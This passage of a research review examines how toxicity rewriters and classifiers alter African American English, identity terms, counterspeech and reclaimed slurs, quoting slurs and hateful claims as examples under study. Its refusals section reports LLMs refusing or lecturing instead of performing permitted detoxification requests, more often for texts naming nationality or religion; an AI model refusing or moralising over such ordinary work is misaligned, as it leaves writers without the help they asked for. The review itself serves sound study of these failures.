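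The researchers also used this score to find which AAE features are associated with the largest gap. They compared four groups: auxiliary forms such as "finna", markers such as habitual "be", words before the verb as in "she done finished", and clause-level features such as negative concord. Tweets with clause-level features had the highest score in all six models. ParaGeDi removed this kind of grammar from "ain't nobody got time". The test compared different tweets, so their length or subject could also have contributed.

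Deas and colleagues found that the GPT models seemed to understand double negation. Understanding a form is a separate ability from producing it, so a model could read "ain't nobody" correctly and still write "nobody".

The models in the paper predicted or chose new words; they did not correct existing sentences, despite the paper's title. A rewriter, by contrast, receives the original words and can copy them. Suppose a model is four times as likely to produce "is" as "be" after "he" when it writes freely. If the presence of "be" in the original message multiplies the odds of "be" over "is" by 20, the model will favour "be" by five to one. The preference for SAE would still exist but would rarely change the rewrite. It would matter more in a rewriter that restructures whole sentences, because it would copy less.

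### Steering a model towards AAE

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* also tests a way to reduce the preference for SAE without retraining. The method, activation steering, changes the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. A model does this in a series of layers, and the output of each layer at each word is called a hidden state. The method has three steps:

1. The researchers ran 7,000 pairs of AAE and SAE texts through the model. At each layer, they subtracted the hidden state for the SAE text from the one for the AAE text and averaged the differences. Scaled to length 1, the average gives a direction *v* that points from SAE towards AAE.
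2. They added noise to the AAE features in 1,200 other sentences, then restored the original hidden state one layer at a time. They selected the four layers where restoring it did most to move the model towards AAE endings.
3. While the model was running, they added the direction to the hidden states *h* in those four layers:

*h*′ = *h* + β*wv*

Here *w* is larger for layers that had more effect in step 2, and β sets the overall strength. The researchers chose β for each model using 1,000 pairs and tested the result on another 2,000. The table gives the percentage of AAE beginnings for which each model chose the AAE ending, and the model's perplexity on AAE and SAE endings that matched their beginnings.

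| Model | AAE ending chosen: before → after | AAE perplexity: before → after | SAE perplexity: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 32.6% → 56.9% | 85.8 → 82.8 | 20.6 → 24.6 |
| Phi-4 | 39.3% → 58.3% | 123.9 → 107.4 | 26.7 → 27.9 |
| Mistral | 29.5% → 50.1% | 82.8 → 77.3 | 23.3 → 23.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 41.3% → 65.4% | 67.7 → 64.1 | 15.5 → 15.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.8% → 66.2% | 142.8 → 133.0 | 28.1 → 28.3 |
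| Gemma-3 | 42.9% → 61.0% | 133.4 → 121.9 | 56.3 → 56.6 |

Steering changed the models' choices much more than their predictions. Llama's perplexity was 4.4 times as high on AAE as on SAE before steering and 4.1 times as high afterwards. The models handled SAE almost the same as before, except for Phi-3, whose perplexity on SAE rose by 19%.

Prompting helped less. Telling the models to treat the two dialects as equivalent raised the share of AAE choices by only 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding four worked examples raised it by 5 to 10. Most LLM rewriters depend on prompts, so these results are a reason to doubt that an instruction to respect dialect would be enough. But the prompts tested did not ask for a rewrite, and an instruction to copy the writer's grammar might work better.

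Three native AAE speakers from the research team compared steered and ordinary continuations of 200 AAE posts without knowing which was which. They judged the steered version a better match for the writer's dialect in 73.0% of cases and the ordinary version in 9.8%. They flagged 35.2% of the ordinary continuations as exaggerated AAE, against 5.1% of the steered ones, so an ordinary model can also fail by exaggerating the dialect.

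*Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* compared real interviews with AAE speakers to text that models wrote as AAE speakers. Negative concord appeared in about 515 of every 10,000 sentences in the real interviews, but in about 23 when GPT-4o mini, the model that wrote the ParaDeHate rewrites, was asked to play an African American interviewee. The models also invented life stories that relied on stereotypes such as absent fathers and violent neighbourhoods.

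The steering researchers did not test the method on rewriting. They also excluded posts with slurs or explicit sexual terms from the comparison by AAE speakers, because models often refuse or rewrite them. A toxicity rewriter would receive many such posts. Anyone adapting the method would need to check that it still removes insults and doesn't add AAE features to messages that had none.

### Earlier work on detoxified language models

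The best-known evidence comes from a 2021 study in which Xu and colleagues applied four techniques to GPT-2 that alter or steer a model to generate less toxic text. Perplexity rose disproportionately on harmless AAE tweets and on tweets that mentioned minority identities. With one technique, it rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless White-aligned tweets and 4.3 on those that mentioned minority identities.

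Another technique, GeDi, steers a model with a second, smaller one. Before steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on White-aligned English. At the strongest setting tested, it was almost 400 times as high. That setting is extreme, but the gap also grew when the other techniques detoxified more strongly.

Xu and colleagues also had crowd workers compare continuations from the detoxified models with those from ordinary GPT-2, for 50 AAE prompts and 50 White-aligned ones. The detoxified models did worse on AAE prompts for topic, fluency and style, with the largest drop for topic. Some of the workers may not have known AAE well, so their judgements of topic are more reliable than their judgements of fluency or style.

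*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* found a similar effect in a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Filtering the model's training data with Perspective worsened its predictions of AAE tweets more than its predictions of White-aligned tweets.

They also measured the toxicity of the models' continuations. Before filtering, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations would score as toxic was 72% for AAE prompts and 59% for White-aligned ones. After the strongest filtering, the figures were 22% and 14%. Human raters saw no such gap. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average toxicity ratings were 0.11 for AAE prompts and 0.10 for White-aligned ones before filtering, and 0.02 and 0.04 afterwards.

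The disagreement suggests that the automatic score exaggerated the difference between dialects, but the two measures are not directly comparable because the automatic figure depends on the worst of 25 continuations, while the human figure is an average over single ones. The human ratings also covered only 100 samples for each model and dialect, with standard errors of up to 0.04, which could have been too few to detect a small gap.

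### How far the findings apply to rewriters

The published outputs show that a rewriter can standardize AAE grammar while editing a toxic message, but not how often this happens or whether it happens to harmless AAE messages.

The translation results apply only if a rewriter converts an AAE sentence into SAE. In that case, it performs much the same operation that Deas and colleagues tested, so it could make the same kinds of mistakes with meaning. The claim that a rewriter would make this conversion is an inference. The results on tweet continuations support it more strongly for LLMs that rewrite whole sentences than for a system such as MaRCo, whose main model is meant to copy the input.

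The 2021 findings are most relevant to ParaGeDi, which applies GeDi's steering method to a paraphraser and, like GeDi, learned toxicity from Jigsaw comments. It is reasonable to infer that ParaGeDi's steering penalizes AAE too, but nobody has measured how much. The findings are much less relevant to prompted LLMs, which don't use this kind of steering.

Much of the evidence also comes from one source. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* and *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* both took their AAE from tweets collected by Blodgett and colleagues, and Deas and colleagues took some of theirs from there too. Across Deas and colleagues' six sources, GPT-4's gap in word overlap between the two directions was largest on these tweets and smallest on the lyrics and focus groups. They link this to how densely each source uses AAE features. The effects may therefore be smaller for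 people who use only a few features of the dialect. Tweets are still a sensible choice for studying rewriters, which mostly work on social media posts.

None of these studies compares how a rewriter edits AAE messages with how it edits SAE messages that have the same meaning, so the claim that rewriters change AAE more than SAE remains an inference.

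## What happens to mentions of identity

When a toxic message names a social group, a rewriter can delete the name, replace it with a vaguer term or refuse the task. The evidence on deletion and replacement consists of a few published outputs, mostly from MaRCo. A large study covers refusals, but all its inputs came from collections of toxic text. The available tests on harmless messages that quote hateful remarks cover classifiers, not rewriters.

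### Deleted and replaced names

MaRCo changed the complaint about "so many black people" into one about "so many people", which hid the prejudice without removing it. The change spares Black readers the insult but also prevents anyone from challenging it.

Hallinan and colleagues illustrate their method by changing "Just talk like a white person" to "Just talk like a good person". They say this eliminates the racial bias and keeps the non-toxic meaning. The first claim is doubtful, because the writer is still telling somebody to change how they speak and now implies that good people speak differently. A stranger wouldn't see that race was involved, but the person receiving the advice might. Removing the prejudice completely would probably require deleting the advice and keeping only the rest of the message, "You'll be fine!"

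Three of the other published samples also name a group:

| Original | CondBERT | MaRCo |
|---|---|---|
| "All these Orientals are the same." | No change in wording | "All of these things are the same." |
| "I just don't like gays and that is my choice" | "gays" becomes "them" | "gays" becomes "the idea" |
| "It is totally valid to say that black people are inferior" | "black people" becomes "many of these people" | The claim becomes "some people are wrong" |

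CondBERT's last output is the clearest case of hidden prejudice. It keeps the claim of inferiority and replaces only the group's name with "these people", and in a conversation about race everyone would know who that means. MaRCo's version removes the prejudice but keeps almost nothing of the original, because none of it was harmless.

MaRCo removed the group's name from all four published samples that refer to an ethnic group or to gay people in ordinary text. ParaGeDi sometimes kept it, as in "I just don't like the Gays." These samples are too few to give a rate, and every input was hostile, so they don't show what either system does with a neutral mention. The human evaluation doesn't help, because Hallinan and colleagues asked workers which of two rewrites was less toxic, and a rewrite that hides a prejudice can do well on that question.

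### Reports of racism and self-descriptions

The sentence about "so many black people" comes from a blog where people report biased remarks by posting the quote, a description of what happened, or both. Hallinan and colleagues collected only the quotes, which makes sense for testing whether MaRCo can detect subtle prejudice. But the person who posted the sentence was probably objecting to it, and a rewriter on a real platform would receive the whole post.

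When a post reports racism, deleting or replacing an identity term can remove the evidence of it. Suppose the post is "My neighbour looked at me and said there's so many black people around." If a rewriter deletes "black", the neighbour has only remarked on a crowd, and the writer seems to be upset about nothing. If a student writes "my teacher told me to talk like a white person" and the rewriter changes "white" to "good", the teacher's prejudice becomes a criticism of the student's manners.

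A self-description can become false if a rewriter removes the identity term. "I'm one of the few black people in this office" describes the office's racial makeup, but without "black" it means that few people work there. Classifiers could send such messages to a rewriter, since they often learn to treat identity terms as signs of toxicity. In a test recorded in the AI Incident Database, an archive of reported failures, a user typed self-descriptions into Perspective, which scored "I am a woman who is deaf" as the most toxic. Perspective's model has changed over the years, so this result may no longer hold.

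Work on detoxified language models gives some indirect evidence. Xu and colleagues found that detoxification made GPT-2 worse at predicting harmless tweets that mention minority identities. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* reports a similar effect on Wikipedia sentences about people from different ethnic groups. Before filtering, the model's loss (average prediction error) was lower for sentences about Hispanic Americans (3.46) than for those about European Americans (3.68). Filtering the training data with Perspective increased the loss most for the sentences about Hispanic Americans. A rewriter built on such a model might be more likely to drop a group's name, though it could also copy the name from the input.

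In the same study, 30.2% of the continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.5 after the strongest filtering contained the word "gay". Human raters judged most of the highest-scoring continuations from strongly detoxified models to be harmless. If developers use such scores to choose between rewrites, they are more likely to pick one that deletes the word.

### Refusals

Im and colleagues removed every text labelled neutral or normal, then gave nine LLMs the instruction "Detoxify the text while preserving the original meaning." The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and seven open models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families.

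| Dataset | Texts | Refusal rates |
|---|---|---|
| Hatebase tweets | about 20,000 | 2.7% (Qwen3 30B) to 16.9% (Mistral) |
| ParaDetox | about 15,000 | 3.7% (Mixtral) to 20.1% (Gemma 3 27B) |
| HateXplain | about 12,000 | up to 32.5% (Mixtral) |

Mixtral refused least often on ParaDetox and most often on HateXplain. Im and colleagues suggest that HateXplain causes more refusals because it names social groups more often. Swearing is a less likely explanation, because only about 20% of the refused HateXplain texts contained a swear word.

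To find out which subjects the models refused most, the researchers calculated a ratio for each category *c*:

*R*(*c*) = share of refusals in category *c* / share of the dataset in category *c*

If texts about religion make up 10% of the data and 15% of the refusals, the ratio is 1.5, which means the model refuses them at about 1.5 times its average rate.

| Category | Mean ratio | Range across the nine models |
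|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 1.63 | 1.22 to 1.94 |
| Religion | 1.49 | 1.15 to 1.81 |
| Political ideologies | 1.36 | 1.11 to 1.52 |
| Gender and sex | 0.81 | 0.73 to 0.90 |

The direction was the same in all nine models for these four categories. Race and sexual orientation were also overrepresented on average, but not in every model. For sexual orientation, the ratio was 1.43 for GPT-4o mini and 0.70 for Mixtral.

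Refusals here also include rewrites with a warning or moral lecture attached, so the ratios don't measure how often people who wrote about religion or nationality received no rewrite.

Another language model, Microsoft's Phi-4, classified which responses were refusals. On a sample of 200 responses, its labels matched the human consensus 87% of the time, while the two human annotators agreed with each other 94.5% of the time. Phi-4 also assigned the categories, but those labels weren't checked against human ones. A slur for Pakistanis, for example, could count as nationality, race or both, and which label Phi-4 assigned would affect the ratios.

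The most serious problem is that the models tended to refuse texts that were more toxic. Suppose a model refuses 30% of severe texts and 5% of mild ones, whatever their target. If 20% of all texts are severe, the model refuses 10% overall. If half the texts about nationality are severe, it refuses 17.5% of those. The ratio for nationality is 1.75, higher than the one Im and colleagues found, although the model has no bias against the subject.

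Comparing texts with equal toxicity scores would only partly solve this, because identity terms can raise the scores themselves. A better test would put different group names into the same sentence and compare the refusal rates. Until somebody runs that test, the ratios show which subjects the models refuse more often, but not whether the group's name is the reason.

Results in other languages also suggest that the ranking may not be general. Race and ethnicity were especially overrepresented in refusals of German texts, while religion was relatively unaffected in Chinese. The texts differed between languages, so language may not be the cause. The form of the request matters too, since translating a text before asking for the rewrite made refusals rarer.

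### Quoted and endorsed hate

People often repeat a hateful claim to reject it. Researchers call such a reply counterspeech, which *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026) defines as a non-aggressive, informed response to hate speech. In one example from the survey, a post claims that Muslims conceived the slave trade, and the reply begins "Slavery long predated Islam". Without the word "Islam", the reply would no longer rebut the claim.

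Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. Somebody who writes "Jews are born greedy" uses the claim, while somebody who writes "it's a medieval myth that Jews are born greedy" mentions it. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether classifiers and LLMs recognize the difference, using pairs of hateful statements and replies written by experts. The table shows how often each system mistook use for mention, and mention for use.

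| System | Replies marked as hateful | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen HateBERT | 24.4% | 77.8% |
| Perspective (toxicity) | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| RoBERTa hate speech classifier | 17.8% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |

The margins of error are between 5 and 10 percentage points, so the ranking of the systems is uncertain. The models are also old. Still, on these figures Perspective would send one reply in five to a rewriter, even though experts wrote the replies to oppose hate.

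The error rate also varied by group. GPT-4 marked 12.2% of replies defending Jewish people as hateful, compared with 4.8% for Muslims, 2.2% for LGBT+ people and 1.2% for women. Gligorić and colleagues conclude that the systems treat the mere mention of some identity terms as unacceptable. They may be right, but the replies differed in more than which group they named. For instance, replies to antisemitic posts might repeat harsher claims.

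GPT-4 marked replies as hateful more often when they had quotation marks (28.6%) than when they didn't (7.2%). Judging by these percentages, probably only about seven replies had quotation marks, so this result is weak on its own. A larger test on replies to misinformation showed the same pattern, with error rates of 25.0% with quotation marks and 9.8% without. Gligorić and colleagues expected this because people who quote somebody word for word tend to repeat more severe language.

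Explaining the distinction to the model helped. With a definition, some examples and an instruction to reason step by step, GPT-4 marked only 1.6% of the replies as hateful. It still recognized 77.6% of the hateful statements, down from 80.0%. This suggests that an LLM can take account of quotation if prompted to, at least when classifying text. The study did not test whether this holds when a model rewrites the replies.

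Even a rewriter that processes the whole message could damage a sentence that reports a prejudice in order to criticize it. CondBERT gives a word the same toxic weight whether the writer endorses it or quotes it. If CondBERT or MaRCo replaced "Jews" with "people" in "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes", the sentence would no longer be about antisemitism. A prompted LLM might do better, but when Gligorić and colleagues explicitly prompted GPT-4 to classify hateful language as used or mentioned, it misclassified 20% of the mentions as uses.

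The replies in that study came from experts. *People who share encounters with racism are silenced online* (Lee, Gligoric and colleagues, 2024) instead examined real posts from a neighbourhood-based social media platform. Five widely used moderation algorithms, including LLMs that were recent at the time, disproportionately flagged posts in which people described being targeted by racism. Human users did too, so adding a human check wouldn't necessarily correct the algorithms.

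In a follow-up experiment, Black Americans who only saw such a post being suppressed had a lower opinion of the community and their place in it. Lee and colleagues studied removal, and rewriting might have a different effect. A rewritten post would stay online, but readers might not realize that it had been about racism.

### When removing a group name is right

A rewriter should sometimes remove an identity term. In "this exam is so gay", "gay" just means "bad", so "this exam is awful" keeps the writer's point without insulting gay people. In "that Muslim idiot scratched my car", the driver's religion has nothing to do with the damage, and keeping "Muslim" would suggest that it did. "That driver scratched my car" preserves the whole complaint.

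These edits work because the writer could still accept the new sentence as a full statement of the complaint. The writer whose message became "There's so many people around" could not, because the complaint was about Black people. It would be more honest to return that message without a rewrite, as ParaDetox workers could do, and to do the same with a bare claim that a group is inferior.

A platform that mainly wants to spare Black readers an insult might reasonably prefer an edit that misrepresents the writer's view. This is easier to defend when the rewriter only suggests a wording, because the writer can decide whether to post the weaker complaint. If the platform makes the change silently, readers are misled about what the writer thinks, and moderators may miss a pattern of racist posts.

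In self-descriptions, reports of discrimination and replies to hate speech, the group's name is usually part of what the writer needs to say, so the case for removing it doesn't apply. If such a message contains a real insult, the rewriter can remove the insult and keep the name. "My idiot boss said he'd never hire a Muslim" can become "My boss said he'd never hire a Muslim", which is more polite and still reports the discrimination.

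## What happens to reclaimed slurs

Whether a slur insults anyone depends on who says it, to whom and with what intent. A rewriter usually receives only the sentence, so it often can't tell a friendly use from a hostile one. Researchers have tested how people, classifiers and LLMs judge posts with reclaimed slurs. Those tests show which posts a platform might send for rewriting, but not what a rewriter would do with them.

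### Disagreement within communities

*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) uses the philosopher Robin Jeshion's distinction between two kinds of reclamation. In pride reclamation, a group adopts a slur as an acceptable name for itself, as many people have done with "queer". In insular reclamation, as with the n-word, members use the slur among themselves to show camaraderie, but it remains unacceptable as a general name for the group. A rewrite that removes the slur can delete the group's name for itself in the first case, and loses the closeness between speaker and listener in the second.

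Members of a group often disagree about whether a slur is reclaimed in a particular post. Chance and colleagues collected 300 posts, 100 each for the n-word, "f\*g" and its variants, and "b\*tch". They recruited 21 annotators through networks for Black, queer and women AI researchers, and each annotator judged a slur aimed at a group they belonged to. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha for the type of reclamation, if any, was 0.05 for the n-word, 0.07 for "f\*g" and 0.18 for "b\*tch". Merging the two types into one "reclaimed" label lowered alpha for the n-word to about -0.03. Annotators agreed somewhat more about whether a post was derogatory, with alphas from 0.19 to 0.33.

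Interviews with seven of the annotators suggest some reasons. One trans interviewee did not reclaim "f\*g" because they saw it as belonging more to cisgender gay men. Both interviewees who discussed the n-word thought that only Black people should use it. One added that the "-er" form signals malice more strongly and that Black speakers more often reclaim the "-a" form. Seven interviews are too few to show how common these views are, but they show that a rewriter can't rely on a single community rule.

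### The n-word in African American English

Chance and colleagues compared the annotators' judgements with Perspective's score for attacks on identity. None of the 100 posts with the n-word scored below 0.40. For each post, annotators said whether they would want a moderation system to report it as hate speech, first if the author was Black and then if not. The average gap between Perspective's score and the share of annotators who said yes was 0.42 for a Black author and 0.14 for an author who wasn't Black.

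Perspective's scores therefore fit the annotators' views much better when the author isn't Black. The gaps are only rough because the score doesn't predict how many people would report a post, but this affects both figures.

One post with an especially large gap was "N\*gga be drunk just like me and my n\*ggas", followed by a crying emoji. It combines a reclaimed slur with habitual "be". A rewriter might return "He is drunk just like me and my friends." That would remove the slur but also weaken the familiarity and lose the habitual meaning.

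*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general-purpose LLMs and four moderation systems on the same 300 posts. It compared each system's answers with the annotators' majority view using Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement. Across all three slurs, kappa ranged from -0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word, only Llama 3.1 8B scored above zero, at 0.04.

The low scores partly reflect disagreement among the annotators. For posts containing the n-word, they agreed no better than chance on whether the use was reclaimed, so the majority view is a weak standard for judging a model.

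The moderation model WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one, so it hardly distinguished between them. Its developers designed it mainly to check conversations with chatbots, not social media posts. A platform that used it to select posts for rewriting would still send all the reclaimed ones to the rewriter.

Chance and Chang also added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompts. This brought GPT-4o and Gemma 2 closer to the annotators' majority view but moved Llama 3.1 further away. They told ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, that reclaimed language doesn't break the rules. This lowered its estimated probability of a violation by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. As a result, the model flagged fewer harmless posts but was also more likely to miss real insults.

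### Queer slurs and the author's identity

In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) built a dataset, QueerReclaimLex, to test how models handle slurs that gender-queer people use without hostility. They started with three million tweets by about 3,000 users who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles, then picked out possibly harmless uses of slurs that the toxicity classifier Detoxify had scored as highly toxic.

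The researchers replaced the slur in each tweet with a blank, producing 109 templates, then filled each blank with eight slurs in turn, including "queer" and "dyke". Because they chose tweets that Detoxify had scored as toxic, the error rates are probably higher than for ordinary posts.

Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged the texts, two per text. Each annotator judged a text once as if its author belonged to the group that the slur targets, and once as if the author did not. They labelled 15.5% of the texts harmful when they treated the author as a member of the group, and 82.4% when they treated the author as an outsider.

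The definition of harm accounts for part of this difference. Using a slur pejoratively or attacking a minority counted as harmful only if an outsider did it, while causing fear of injury or defending an oppressive system counted as harmful whoever did it. The detailed definition may also help explain why these annotators agreed on 83% of the in-group judgements, while those in the study by Chance and colleagues agreed so little.

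Perspective and Detoxify receive no information about the author, so they give a text the same score whoever wrote it. If a text is harmless from an in-group author but harmful from an outsider, they must misjudge it in one of the two cases. Both wrongly flagged many of the texts that were harmless from an in-group author and missed more than half of those that were harmful from an outsider.

Dorn and colleagues tested three LLMs with increasing amounts of context: no information about the author, a statement of whether the author was an in-group member, and that statement plus four worked examples that explained the right answer. The table shows selected results for in-group authors. Precision is the share of flagged texts that annotators considered harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the model flagged.

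| Model and prompt | Precision | Recall | Estimated false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no author information | 0.18 | 0.97 | 81% |
| GPT-3.5, identity and examples | 0.31 | 0.90 | 37% |
| LLaMA 2, no author information | 0.19 | 0.90 | 70% |
| LLaMA 2, identity only | 0.18 | 0.92 | 77% |
| LLaMA 2, identity and examples | 0.40 | 0.78 | 21% |
| Mistral, no author information | 0.24 | 0.65 | 38% |
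| Mistral, identity and examples | 0.32 | 0.28 | 11% |

The last column is not in the paper. It comes from the formula

false positive rate = recall × *h* × (1/precision − 1) / (1 − *h*),

where *h* is the share of texts that are harmful, here 0.155. The results are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

Stating the author's identity helped little by itself. GPT-3.5 improved somewhat, but LLaMA 2 flagged slightly more harmless texts. Adding worked examples made a much larger difference for both models. Mistral also flagged fewer harmless texts with the examples, but it then missed 72% of the harmful ones. All three models are old, and current ones may improve more with the statement alone.

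The models also relied too much on the slur itself. Without author information, the choice of slur explained at least 19% of the variation in each LLM's scores, but no more than 5% of the variation in the annotators' labels. The models relied on the slur less as the researchers added context to the prompt.

In some texts, the writer indicates that they belong to the group the slur targets, for example by writing "some of us" after the slur. Dorn and colleagues report that the models performed worst on these 464 texts. The highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was only 0.24.

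That conclusion may be too harsh. The published recall figures suggest that only about 15 of these texts were harmful, and when harm is that rare, even a modest false positive rate gives low precision. GPT-3.5's false positive rate on these texts works out to roughly 60% without author information, compared with about 81% overall. It may have used clues such as "us", although it still flagged most of the harmless texts.

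### Slang that sounds like an insult

Reclaimed slurs are one part of queer slang. For *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) collected 3,405 harmless examples of more than 500 slang terms from Reddit, film and television subtitles, and podcasts. One researcher labelled most of them, and volunteers checked a sample.

The team measured the false positive rates of two classifiers on the collection. One, which helps to filter training text for language models, wrongly marked 7.81% of the examples as toxic. The other, a version of HateBERT trained to detect implicit hate speech, wrongly marked 31.16%.

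The filter raises fewer false alarms than HateBERT largely because it flags less text overall, not necessarily because it handles slang better. Veloso and colleagues also ran both classifiers on 395 harmful and 395 harmless examples from their raw data. The filter caught only 29% of the harmful examples, while HateBERT caught 80%.

Examples with reclaimed slurs received the highest toxicity scores, but some other terms scored about as high. In queer slang, "cunty" is praise, especially for someone's femininity. Veloso and colleagues suspect that the classifiers treat it as a misogynistic insult. A rewriter that made the same mistake and replaced "cunty" with "unpleasant" would turn a compliment into a criticism.

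The classifiers also gave high scores to "throw shade" (to insult someone subtly) and "drag family", though neither contains a slur. Both terms come from drag slang, much of which originated in African American and Latine communities. Errors on such terms could therefore especially affect queer people of colour.

### Detecting reclamation in three languages

A rewriter could leave reclaimed slurs unchanged if a classifier identified them. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta et al., 2026) describes a competition to build such a classifier. Nineteen teams tried to identify reclaimed language in posts about LGBTQ+ topics. The competition ranked them by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for reclaimed and other posts.

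| Language | Posts | Labelled reclaimed | Annotator agreement (alpha) | Best macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1,811 | 346 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 1,461 | 221 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| English | 1,711 | 147 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

The English score is weaker than it looks, because a system that never chose the "reclaimed" label would score about 0.48. The labels may also limit how well a system can do. In one English post labelled as reclaimed, the writer jokes about transmissions by claiming to use a slur for trans people only when talking about car repairs, which is not obviously reclamation.

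The high Italian score may depend partly on vocabulary. In the Italian test set, *forci*, a respelling of a slur for gay men, appeared only in reclaimed posts, while "trans" appeared in 451 non-reclaimed posts and only five reclaimed ones. A system could score well by learning such associations without detecting the writer's intent. Ferrando and colleagues also searched for posts with words such as "pride" and "rainbow", so reclaimed uses without these words may be harder to detect.

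### One sentence in three rewriters

The annotation guidelines for *SLAyiNG* include the sentence "I love hanging out at my local dyke bar!" If the writer is a lesbian describing a place she likes, a rewriter should leave the sentence unchanged. The outcomes below are predictions based on each rewriter's design, not published results.

If its list includes "dyke", the simplest word-list rewriter deletes the word, turning "I love hanging out at my local dyke bar!" into "I love hanging out at my local bar!" The sentence is still friendly, but it no longer mentions lesbians. CondBERT, which would replace the word instead, might write "my local sports bar", which would be false as well as less specific.

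**A classifier-guided rewriter.** Suppose the system generates three candidates and multiplies their scores for non-toxicity and similarity. The numbers are invented.

| Candidate ending | Non-toxicity | Similarity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "my local dyke bar!" | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| "my local lesbian bar!" | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| "my local bar!" | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

If the toxicity classifier has learned to associate the neutral word "lesbian" with abuse, it penalizes rewrites that contain that word as well as those that keep the reclaimed slur. The system then picks a rewrite that deletes the reference to lesbians, even though replacing the slur with "lesbian" would have kept the reference politely.

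An LLM told to detoxify the sentence and keep its meaning would probably change "dyke bar" to "lesbian bar". This describes the same place but replaces the writer's own word with one an outsider might use. The model might instead leave the sentence unchanged, since "I love" and "my local" suggest goodwill, or add a warning about offensive language. An instruction to leave reclaimed slurs alone might help, although the mixed results in *Policy Over Purpose* show that definitions don't help every model.

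### The speaker-identity dilemma

The speaker's identity is an important clue to whether a slur is harmful. Dorn and colleagues gave this information to the LLMs they tested in a plain statement, such as "An ingroup member wrote the following post." A real platform would have to ask users about their identities or infer them, and both methods create problems.

Results from the MultiPRIDE competition suggest that profile information may not help much. For Italian and Spanish, the organizers ran one contest with posts alone and another with the authors' biographies added. Of the 24 systems with scores in both, including the organizers' own baselines, 15 did worse with the biographies. The largest improvement was about 0.03. Some teams blamed biographies such as "Music lover", which add words but give no clue about the author's relationship to the slur.

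In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) trained a model to estimate from tweets and biographies whether an author belonged to the LGBTQ+ community. Their systems scored below the baselines, which just attached the biography to the post. This result shows no accuracy gain to weigh against the privacy risk, though it doesn't prove that estimating identity is useless, because the systems differed in other ways too.

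Tedeschini and Fasulo say their model isn't intended to identify or expose anyone's LGBTQ+ identity, but others could use such a model to do so. If a platform stored its estimates, a leak could reveal a person's sexuality to family, an employer or a hostile government. A wrong estimate could cause the same harm. Chance and colleagues reject predicting authors' identities to improve moderation, because it would support surveillance.

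If people can declare their identity, the rewriter doesn't have to guess it, but anyone can lie. A harasser could write "as a gay man" before an insult or tick a box in his profile. To check these claims, a platform would have to demand proof of sexuality or ethnicity, which would be even more intrusive. People who haven't come out would also have to choose between revealing their identity and having the rewriter treat them as outsiders.

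Even reliable information about an author's identity wouldn't always show whether a slur is harmful. In QueerReclaimLex, in-group uses were more likely to be harmful when the author applied the slur to somebody else. A gay man can use a slur to humiliate another gay man, and belonging to one part of the LGBTQ+ community doesn't entitle him to reclaim every anti-queer slur. The rewriter would also need information about whom the message was for and how that person would take it.

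### The case for removing every slur

A platform could avoid these questions by removing slurs no matter who uses them. This rule needs no information about users, and they can't evade it by lying about their identity. Removing a slur is also always a correct edit under the word-based definition of toxicity.

The strongest reason for such a rule is that the slur can hurt other readers. A post meant for friends can reach someone who has heard the same word during an assault and can't tell that the writer means it kindly. Some members of the group also reject reclamation and may not want to see the slur from anyone. One person Chance and colleagues interviewed did not know whether sparing readers this harm would justify harming people who use the word.

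The rule mainly harms the groups that the slurs were meant to insult. It would remove "queer" from ordinary self-descriptions, although many queer people accept it as a neutral term. It could also remove the evidence from reports of abuse, such as a source tweet for QueerReclaimLex whose writer recalls a man calling them "a f\*ggot". Annotators never judged such recollections harmful when they assumed the author belonged to the group.

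A general rule of removing slurs is easier to justify for the n-word in a public forum with a mixed audience than for "queer" in a group for queer people. It is hard to justify for posts that report abuse, wherever they appear. Even where the rule is reasonable, it justifies removing only the slur, not correcting the writer's grammar or replacing their other slang.

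## Does rewriting normalize marginalized speech?

A rewriter that turns "he be late" into "he is late" moves the sentence towards the dominant register, the style and variety of English that institutions treat as neutral or correct. When the original is in a marginalized variety or style, this movement is called normalization. Xu and colleagues made a related charge against detoxified language models, arguing that they force marginalized users to switch to another variety or hide their identity. Applied to rewriters, the charge consists of five claims:

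1. African American English (AAE) and in-group queer speech are complete ways of speaking, not faulty versions of the standard.
2. Rewriters systematically move them towards the dominant register.
3. Removing the offence does not require that move.
4. The speakers do not choose it.
5. Being rewritten in this way harms them.

The full charge needs all five. If the speakers choose the change, for example, the rewriter is doing them a service.

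### AAE, queer slang and the idea of a standard

Flores and Rosa (2015), in *Undoing Appropriateness*, describe a widespread consensus among researchers who study language education that AAE is a legitimate variety with a system of patterns comparable to that of Standard English. "He be late" follows the rules of that system, so a rewriter that changes it has not corrected a mistake.

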